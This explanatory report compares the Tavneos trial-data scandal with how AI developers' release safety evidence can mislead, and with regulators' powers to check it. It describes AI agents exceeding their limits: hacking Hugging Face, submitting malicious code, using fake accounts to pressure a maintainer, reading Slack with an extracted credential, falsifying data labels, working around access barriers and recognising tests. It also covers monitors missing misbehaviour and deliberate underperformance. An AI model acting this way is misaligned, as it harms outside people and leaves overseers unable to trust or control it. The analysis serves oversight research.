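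Amgen disputes the charge of untrue statements. It says that every statement the FDA cites was accurate and that no regulation required ChemoCentryx to describe the re-judging. It also complains that the agency added this charge only after Amgen had refused to withdraw the drug. The timing may look bad, but it doesn't affect whether the charge is true. The FDA cites its rule that an application must include all information pertinent to evaluating the drug. A failed first analysis of the only pivotal trial seems clearly to fall under that rule.

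### What Duke found

Amgen offered in January 2026 to have outside experts judge all 331 patients again, and then hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to do it. Duke's panel did not know the patients' treatment groups or the earlier decisions. The FDA's notice put this blinding at risk because it published the nine patients' identifiers, groups and outcomes while the review was still under way. Duke had the panel members confirm that they had not seen the information.

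By Duke's count, 61.4 percent of patients on avacopan and 52.4 percent of those on prednisone reached sustained remission. Amgen reports the difference as 9.8 points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.3 to 19.9. This easily meets the test for non-inferiority but narrowly misses the test for superiority, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0282 against a threshold of 0.025 (two-sided, 0.056 against 0.05).

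| Analysis | Who chose the cases to judge | Two-sided p-value for superiority at week 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | Committee judged the trial's patients under the original process | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | Unblinded company staff chose nine patients for a new decision | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | Blinded panel judged all patients again | 0.056 |

Amgen presents Duke's work as confirmation of the drug's effect, and the work does offer some support. The estimated difference is not far below the original 12.5 points. Duke also agreed with four of the five changes at week 52, so ChemoCentryx's staff seem to have found several mistakes.

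The overall comparison is less helpful to Amgen. Duke's panel agreed with 92.7 percent of the earlier week-52 decisions, which implies that it reached a different answer for about 24 patients. Many of these were probably difficult cases rather than clear errors, but there were evidently far more debatable decisions than the five that ChemoCentryx reopened at week 52. Once a blinded panel had reviewed every patient, the result was no longer statistically significant. Of the three analyses, only the one in which unblinded staff had chosen the cases showed superiority.

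Robert Gibbons, a biostatistician at the University of Chicago whom Amgen engaged, argues that a result which narrowly misses the threshold is about as good evidence as one that narrowly meets it. He is right, and the FDA has sometimes acted accordingly. In 2017 it approved betrixaban, a drug to prevent blood clots, with a p-value of 0.054. But the FDA could see that near miss and decide how much it mattered, whereas with Tavneos the company took that decision away from the agency.

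Gibbons also says the usual concern about repeated testing does not apply to Duke's work, because it involved no new unplanned test of the drug. The FDA had already rejected this approach in its April notice, before Duke finished, saying that only the first analysis can count. It argued that each new round of judging raises the risk of a false positive, that another panel may reach different answers for reasons unrelated to the drug, and that people now know the earlier results.

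This goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing from Duke's findings. A blinded review of every patient avoids the selection that biased the second analysis, and it suggests that avacopan may help somewhat more patients than prednisone does. But the FDA is right not to restore the approval based on the review alone, since that would reward companies for hiding failed results.

### Is the drug still worth having?

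Amgen also argues that Tavneos is useful even if it is no better than prednisone at producing remission. In ADVOCATE, the typical patient on avacopan took over 80 percent less steroid than the typical patient in the comparison group, and fewer patients on avacopan relapsed. More than 8,000 people in the United States have taken the drug, and about 3,500 were taking it in February 2026. For some of them, avoiding months of steroids may matter more than a few percentage points in the remission rate.

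Much of the other evidence comes from studies that did not randomly assign patients to the drug. Amgen cites a recent study of insurance claims in which people on Tavneos relapsed at 0.81 times the rate of people on standard care alone. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.59 to 1.13, so the data are also compatible with no difference. When the FDA approved Tavneos, it required a new randomised study, mainly to examine safety. According to the April notice, that study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients.

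The drug also carries a risk of serious liver damage. The FDA identified 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably linked to avacopan in reports up to October 2024, and eight of the patients died. Some cases involved vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts that drain bile from the liver gradually disappear. Amgen says that all the fatal cases of this syndrome came from Japan, and that no cases of any severity had been reported in the United States or the European Union by January 2026. It also says that doctors can manage the risk by testing patients' blood. The FDA has not made safety a separate ground for withdrawal, but it argues that there is no reliable evidence of a benefit to weigh against the risk.

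### What has happened since

Jayne and others published the main paper on ADVOCATE in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The journal retracted it in June 2026 after the FDA's findings, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*.

Europe moved faster than the United States. In June, the EMA's drug committee recommended that the European Commission revoke Tavneos's authorisation because it doubted the integrity of the trial data, according to BioCentury's *CHMP joins FDA in challenging Tavneos' approval basis* (2026). The formal revocation followed in August. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reported that European regulators then set out their concerns about the trial in more detail.

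In the United States, Amgen has asked for a hearing before a public committee of outside advisers. Moran (2026) reports in *Amgen makes its case for hearing to keep Tavneos* that the company filed its evidence on 23 July, shortly before the 29 July deadline. When the FDA announced the proposal, it said Tavneos can stay on the market until Amgen withdraws it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal. The commissioner also decides whether to grant the hearing.

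As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have ruled on Amgen's request, and the drug still has its US approval. The agency also has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for the post in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

### Why Zolgensma stayed on the market

The FDA does not always try to withdraw a drug when it learns that the application contained altered data. In May 2019 it approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A month later the maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that some data from product tests in mice had been manipulated. AveXis had known since March, before the approval.

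The FDA criticised the delay but kept the drug on the market, because the altered data came from mice and were a small part of the application. The trials in children still supported the drug after the agency set the mouse data aside. Tavneos, by contrast, had only one pivotal trial, and the changes affected that trial's main result.

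## What safety evidence do AI developers offer at release, and how can it mislead?

When AI developers release a model, they publish test results on what it can do, how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it breaks rules. They also publish some findings from outside testers and an argument that the release is safe enough. Most of the numbers are probably accurate, but nobody knows how well they predict harm, and the developer chooses which tests, runs and versions of the model to report. No regulator, court or outside investigator appears to have shown that a leading developer fabricated safety data, though outsiders have seldom been able to find out.

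### What one system card contains

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI points to Astra's stronger protections and argues that the model is harder to trick than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and breaks rules less often in tests. A monitoring system checks for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools.

OpenAI also found that this monitoring had become less reliable. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because the model had done better than Sol in tests of whether a model respects restrictions. Much of the company's argument for release therefore depends on those tests.

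The table shows some of the results that OpenAI reported, each with the harm it stands in for. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harm it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions hidden in web pages or files, in at least one of 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% | An attacker takes over a user's AI agent |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 19% | 64% | An agent ignores limits that its user's employer has set |
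| Attacks an off-limits server when its assigned task is very hard | 0% | 55.4% | An agent breaks into systems nobody asked it to touch |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 3.4% | 18.8% | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data, deleted files |
| Seriously misbehaves when given past tasks from OpenAI's staff | 0.063% | 0.135% | Harm during everyday use |

None of these percentages estimates how often harm will happen. OpenAI made most of the tests deliberately hard and ran many of them without the public product's safeguards. Validating such a metric, as researchers tried to do with plaque, would require test scores and later counts of real harm for many models. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so for now the best way to judge a test is by how closely it resembles the harm.

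Tests of ability are easiest to interpret when the model succeeds. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one assessment Astra found previously unknown software flaws and chained them together to escape a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra clearly has the skill, but the resulting damage would depend on the safeguards and on who gets past them. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Even a success needs checking, because the model may only have found a shortcut. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, announced in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

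Developers use refusal rates as a proxy for how much help a malicious person could get from a model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on these tests, but the comparison favors newer models because OpenAI built its main set of prompts around cases that existing models handled badly, and it generated the prompts for another test to defeat earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe, and each mishandles 10 percent of requests, but not the same ones. If testers collect the requests that the old model mishandled, the old model will score zero on them and the new one about 90 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores on the prompts generated to defeat them are "expected". Astra may well be safer, but these scores exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount.

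A success rate for single attempts can also mislead, because an attacker can try many times. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make about 330 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The 8.5 percent figure in the table is more informative because Gray Swan, the company that ran that test, counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts worked.

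### Tests of unsanctioned behaviour

OpenAI wrote the off-limits server test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Testers gave each model hacking challenges that were extremely difficult or impossible and left a second copy of the answer on a server outside the task. Sol often attacked that server, but Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging because OpenAI had not trained it on tasks built to resemble the test. But the test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that a score of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. A test written after an accident is good at detecting a repeat of it but may do little to reveal other kinds of failure.

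The test on past staff tasks is the closest to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models produce it again while another AI model simulated the tools. An automated monitor graded the results and flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

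The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI had found less revealing in Astra than in earlier models. As a hypothetical example, suppose each model had seriously misbehaved 90 times, and the monitor had caught 80 percent of Sol's cases but only 40 percent of Astra's. It would have raised 72 flags for Sol and 36 for Astra, close to the real figures, even though the two models had behaved equally badly. OpenAI believes that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the chain of thought, so a real improvement probably explains at least part of the drop in flags. But the size of that improvement is uncertain, because the monitor may also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour.

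OpenAI's monitor also has a higher severity level, for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and neither model triggered it. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. In this test, that upper limit is about one in 18,000. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still take as many as 55 such actions daily, even if the monitor missed nothing in the test.

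### What the outside testers found

In simulated hacking challenges, UK AISI tested whether Astra would turn to a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions were unclear about using the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first, but in some runs it went ahead after only automated replies. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

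Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's chain of thought mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Given this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was either well or badly behaved.

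OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both sets of findings, which weaken its argument for release. The company relies on Astra's good behaviour in tests to compensate for weaker monitoring, and Apollo's objection applies to that kind of test.

### The UK institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, on a capture-the-flag challenge. In this kind of test, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

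In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model's chain of thought described the maintainer as a simulated character, so an obvious explanation was that it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one.

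Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

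It took about four pieces of added information, on average, before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

A developer who only asked the model questions would have concluded that the information had solved the problem, because the model's answers improved even though its behavior did not. Interviews are easy to run, so developers may be tempted to treat a model's answers about right and wrong as a surrogate for what it will do. Five of the six other models the investigators tested showed a similar gap between answers and behavior, though its size depended on the question. When the investigators simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in only three of the seven models.

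An explicit prohibition worked much better than information about harm. When the investigators also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Astra's attacks had also almost disappeared once its instructions more clearly ruled out the internet. This helps users who can foresee what to forbid, but 3 in 25 is still a high failure rate for a direct order.

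The investigators then built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, Astra in 32 percent and Sol in 7 percent. GPT-5.5, an older model, never did. But when GPT-5.5 gave up, the reasons in its chain of thought were mostly practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task, so its perfect score may reflect a lack of skill. A more capable model with the same inclinations could do much worse, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra.

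Anthropic's newer models did far better. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

The safeguards were off in the July test, so it is weak evidence of how likely the products that the public uses are to cause harm. But Anthropic treated such incidents as evidence about its models. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. Its earlier tests had evidently made it overconfident.

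### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose a safety check wrongly passes an unsafe model 5 percent of the time. If a developer runs the check five times independently and reports only the best run, the chance that an unsafe model appears to pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or about 23 percent. The reported result is true, since the model did pass that run.

The published pass also becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a single run 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 5 percent of the time, so a pass is 19 times as likely from the safe model. If the developer reports the best of five runs, the safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, but the unsafe model also has more chances to pass, and the ratio falls to about 4.4. A reader who doesn't know about the other four runs will give the result far too much weight.

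In practice, runs are rarely independent. If a developer repeats the same questions on the same model, the results will tend to agree and the inflation will be smaller than this. It will be larger if staff adjust the model, the instructions or the grading between runs, because each adjustment creates another opportunity to get a good result by luck. They may do this without intending to cheat. An engineer is more likely to look for a fault in the test after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. ChemoCentryx's staff went through the Tavneos data in much the same way.

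The best-documented example of selective reporting in AI comes from a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in "The Leaderboard Illusion" that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and argued that it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more versions than another. That may be fair to rival developers, but a reader who sees one score and doesn't know about the other 26 can still be misled.

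### Weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities

A developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous benefits from a weak test. UK AISI has found that standard tests limit the computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing an attack on each try. It will usually fail if the developer tests it once, but a criminal who makes 100 independent tries has an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

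Refusals can also hide an ability, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do so without being caught by its monitors, but only when researchers had instructed it to. The company is unlikely to have understated Astra's hacking ability by much, since it placed the model at its highest threshold. The concern is greater for models placed just below a threshold, because a weak test could change the developer's decision.

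### Changing the grader or the threshold

A change in how testers grade answers can reverse the ranking of two models. HealthBench is a public test of how well and how safely a model answers medical questions. Because its grading tends to reward longer answers, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main version of the test, GPT-5.5 led Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trailed it by 56.5 to 58.3 afterward. The adjustment is sensible, because padding doesn't make medical advice safer. OpenAI published the formula and both sets of scores. If it had published only the adjusted scores, readers could not have seen that the ranking depended on the adjustment.

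OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Each change may be justified, but together they make it hard for outsiders to follow one measure over several years.

Thresholds leave room for judgement as well. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would have applied equally to a score below the range. The only way to be sure that a developer would have raised them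 in that case is to have it write down beforehand when it will discount a result. Drug companies similarly have to finish their statistical analysis plan before unblinding a trial.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions may do well on the test without being safer in general. The safest precaution is to write the test after training has finished, as OpenAI did for its test of how Astra responds to warnings. OpenAI's fixed set of attack prompts offers less protection. OpenAI drew half of them from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, which implies that the other half came from attackers whose methods may have appeared in Astra's training.

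An average score can hide a model's weakness against unfamiliar attacks. If a model resisted 100 percent of familiar attacks and 96 percent of an equal number of unfamiliar ones, the combined score would be 98 percent. The failure rate against unfamiliar attacks, the ones that matter after release, would be 4 percent, twice the published rate of 2 percent.

### Testing one version and releasing another

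Outside testers often receive a model before the developer has finished it. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Late changes may be small, but the testers have to rely on the developer's word for that. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic uses the final version of the model unless it specifies otherwise, and notes which level of safeguards each test involved.

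The product can also change after the tests. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An agent that works continuously has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question, so the original results may not apply to it.

The version of a model that a developer tests can perform very differently from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked about 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained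 the models on test questions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The scores seem to have come from real tests, but it was misleading to suggest that one model had achieved them all.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety evaluation is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Some models now often recognise that they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. A model may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it treats its surroundings as simulated, or be more careful than usual if it recognises that its behaviour is being tested.

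In 89 percent of runs of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, Astra's chain of thought included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Because they were fabricated, its attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target. But in July, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when it was a real person. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation.

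Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI suggests treating such a test much like one whose questions were in the training data. When it compared Astra with Sol on past staff tasks, it tried to allow for the problem by excluding tasks where either model's chain of thought mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. The exclusion helps, but it removes only the cases in which a model wrote its suspicion down, and OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

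Each new generation of AI models may score better on safety tests partly because it is better at recognising them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to separate this effect from real improvements in safety. Drug researchers have a simpler problem, since a tumour or a blood vessel can't behave differently because somebody is measuring it.

### Corrections to published results

Developers sometimes correct their system cards after release. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limits to make clear that an absence of failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A more prominent warning would have helped anyone judging the model on release day. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. Its correction note doesn't give the old scores, so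 readers can't tell from the note whether the error had favoured the model.

Anthropic's corrections range from trivial to important. A day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic fixed two typos in model names, corrected its account of an outside group's findings and removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) matters more for safety. The document, dated 7 April, sets out the company's case that the risks from Mythos Preview's own behaviour were acceptable. Three days later Anthropic clarified that its staff had tested one key component of the monitoring system against deliberate attack, not the full system. The original wording noticeably overstated the evidence, because a monitoring system can fail where its parts connect even if each part works.

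These look like ordinary mistakes by people writing hundreds of pages to a deadline. The companies published dated notes about them, which is better than silently replacing the file. But the notes cover only the errors somebody noticed, and most of the evidence needed to find errors is inside the companies.

### Error, selective reporting and fabrication

The misconfigured HealthBench run was an error, because OpenAI meant to run one test and ran another. In selective reporting, the figures come from real tests, but the developer's choice of which ones to show misleads readers, as happened with Llama 4. Fabrication means inventing results or altering the records behind them. All three can cause the same harm to the public, but proving each requires different evidence. An outsider can sometimes detect an error from the published numbers alone. Proving selective reporting requires a list of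 every run, and proving fabrication usually requires the raw records and some knowledge of who changed them.

As of December 2026, the public evidence points to several errors and at least one clear case of selective reporting by a leading developer, involving a popularity ranking. It does not appear to include any proven fabrication of safety data. The system cards also disclose much that a dishonest company would have left out, such as Astra's weaker monitoring and Anthropic's higher estimate of risk. Biogen's submission of its failed trial counted in its favour for the same reason.

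This is only modestly reassuring, because a company can be candid about several weaknesses and still hide the result that would have stopped the release. Before the shareholders' lawsuit, the public evidence on Tavneos contained no sign of fabrication either. The FDA also had far more of the underlying data than anyone outside an AI company normally sees.

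## Who can check an AI developer's safety evidence today?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers to check an AI developer's safety evidence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model with the same access as the developer's own staff, and fine a company that refuses to withdraw a model. In the United States, California makes large developers publish their safety rules and penalises false statements about risk, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Government testing institutes and independent groups see only what developers agree to show them. Neither EU nor US law appears to require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

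### What the Commission can ask for

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly those that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Only the European Commission may enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office, according to Article 88 as published by Springlex.

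The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out each power. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover transcripts, run logs and grading code, if officials can explain why they need them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

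Unlike a drug company, which must send the FDA its patient data, an AI developer doesn't have to send the Commission its full test records, so officials can ask only for records they know or guess exist. The same weakness kept the FDA from seeing the first Tavneos analysis.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can at least fine a developer that intentionally or negligently replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. ChemoCentryx's answer to the FDA, which left out the first database lock, would probably have counted as incomplete.

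But the Commission has only five years from the day of the offence to impose a fine. The FDA asked ChemoCentryx about its dates in December 2020 and learned the truth in late June 2025, so under the European rule it would have had about six months left to act. Any formal step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

### Testing the model from the inside

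*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, or when officials are investigating a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out what access the Commission could require, including access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper them. With this access, they could check whether the developer had tested the version it released, or run their own tests on a model without its safeguards.

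The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is valuable because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them.

When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, since much of their experience comes from testing models for the leading companies.

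The rules cover access to models in much more detail than access to people. Articles 91 to 93 and the July regulation do not expressly allow officials to enter a developer's offices or question its staff. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its internal testing and safeguards, but the company chooses who represents it. The first Tavneos analysis came to light through a lawsuit in which lawyers could question staff under oath.

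The July regulation also does not require the Commission to publish what it finds. The Commission has to protect business secrets, though it can override a company's confidentiality claim if the interest in disclosure is strong enough. The company then has one week to object.

### Stopping a release in Europe

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its turnover.

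The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster in emergencies by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without first opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and there must be initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

The Commission can stop the release of an AI model, but it has to justify doing so. A drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it, so delay and missing evidence count against the company. In Europe they help the AI developer, because a model goes on sale unless officials intervene. If a developer tells the Commission little before a launch, officials may not have enough evidence to act in time.

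In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. A company that builds products on another company's model can also complain to the Commission if it believes the developer has broken the rules, according to *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice when a model behaves worse than its system card suggests, but they are unlikely to know what happened in the developer's own tests.

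### The code of practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed.

The code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The first exception is reasonable for minor updates. But the developer makes the initial judgement that a new model is similar enough, and the previous section's examples of changed graders and outdated tests show that such comparisons can be debatable.

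Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more. Even a few samples help a reader understand what a test involved, but five are far too few to check a reported failure rate. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is

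1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. The AI Office would need several hundred samples, chosen in a way the developer couldn't influence, to estimate a rate that low.

### Does the law cover tests that go wrong?

The Commission's first known enforcement effort concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

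*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Their argument starts from the definition of a general-purpose model. As quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, the definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so on a plain reading the definition excludes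 it.

The argument is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute about 5 percent of the agents in the attack to Sol in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If Sol was already on the European market in July, the exclusion for models not yet on the market would not apply to it.

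A separate clause of the Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test if the model escapes. The Act's definition seems to be written for planned trials, which favours the companies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's preamble gives that reading some support, since it refers to managing risks over a model's entire life.

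The lawyers seem to have the better argument when a prototype never went on sale, while the Commission's argument seems stronger for a model that did. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU's inspection powers would not apply at the stage when both break-ins happened.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

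When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can comply by disclosing that none were involved. It can also publish the summary the same day, which leaves outsiders no time to check it before the model is released.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. "Misleading" might cover a company that ran a safety test five times and reported only the best run. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

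Enforcing this rule would be hard without the underlying records. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not expressly require them to keep every transcript and run log. California's attorney general can subpoena records and testimony in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

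Such a reason is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other employees have California's general protection for reporting illegal conduct. In the Tavneos case, staff at the contractor and an outside statistician knew about parts of the re-judging, but there is no public sign that any of them told the FDA. Legal protection makes reporting safer, but people also have to recognise that something is wrong.

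Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 clearly covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office has no power to test the models itself.

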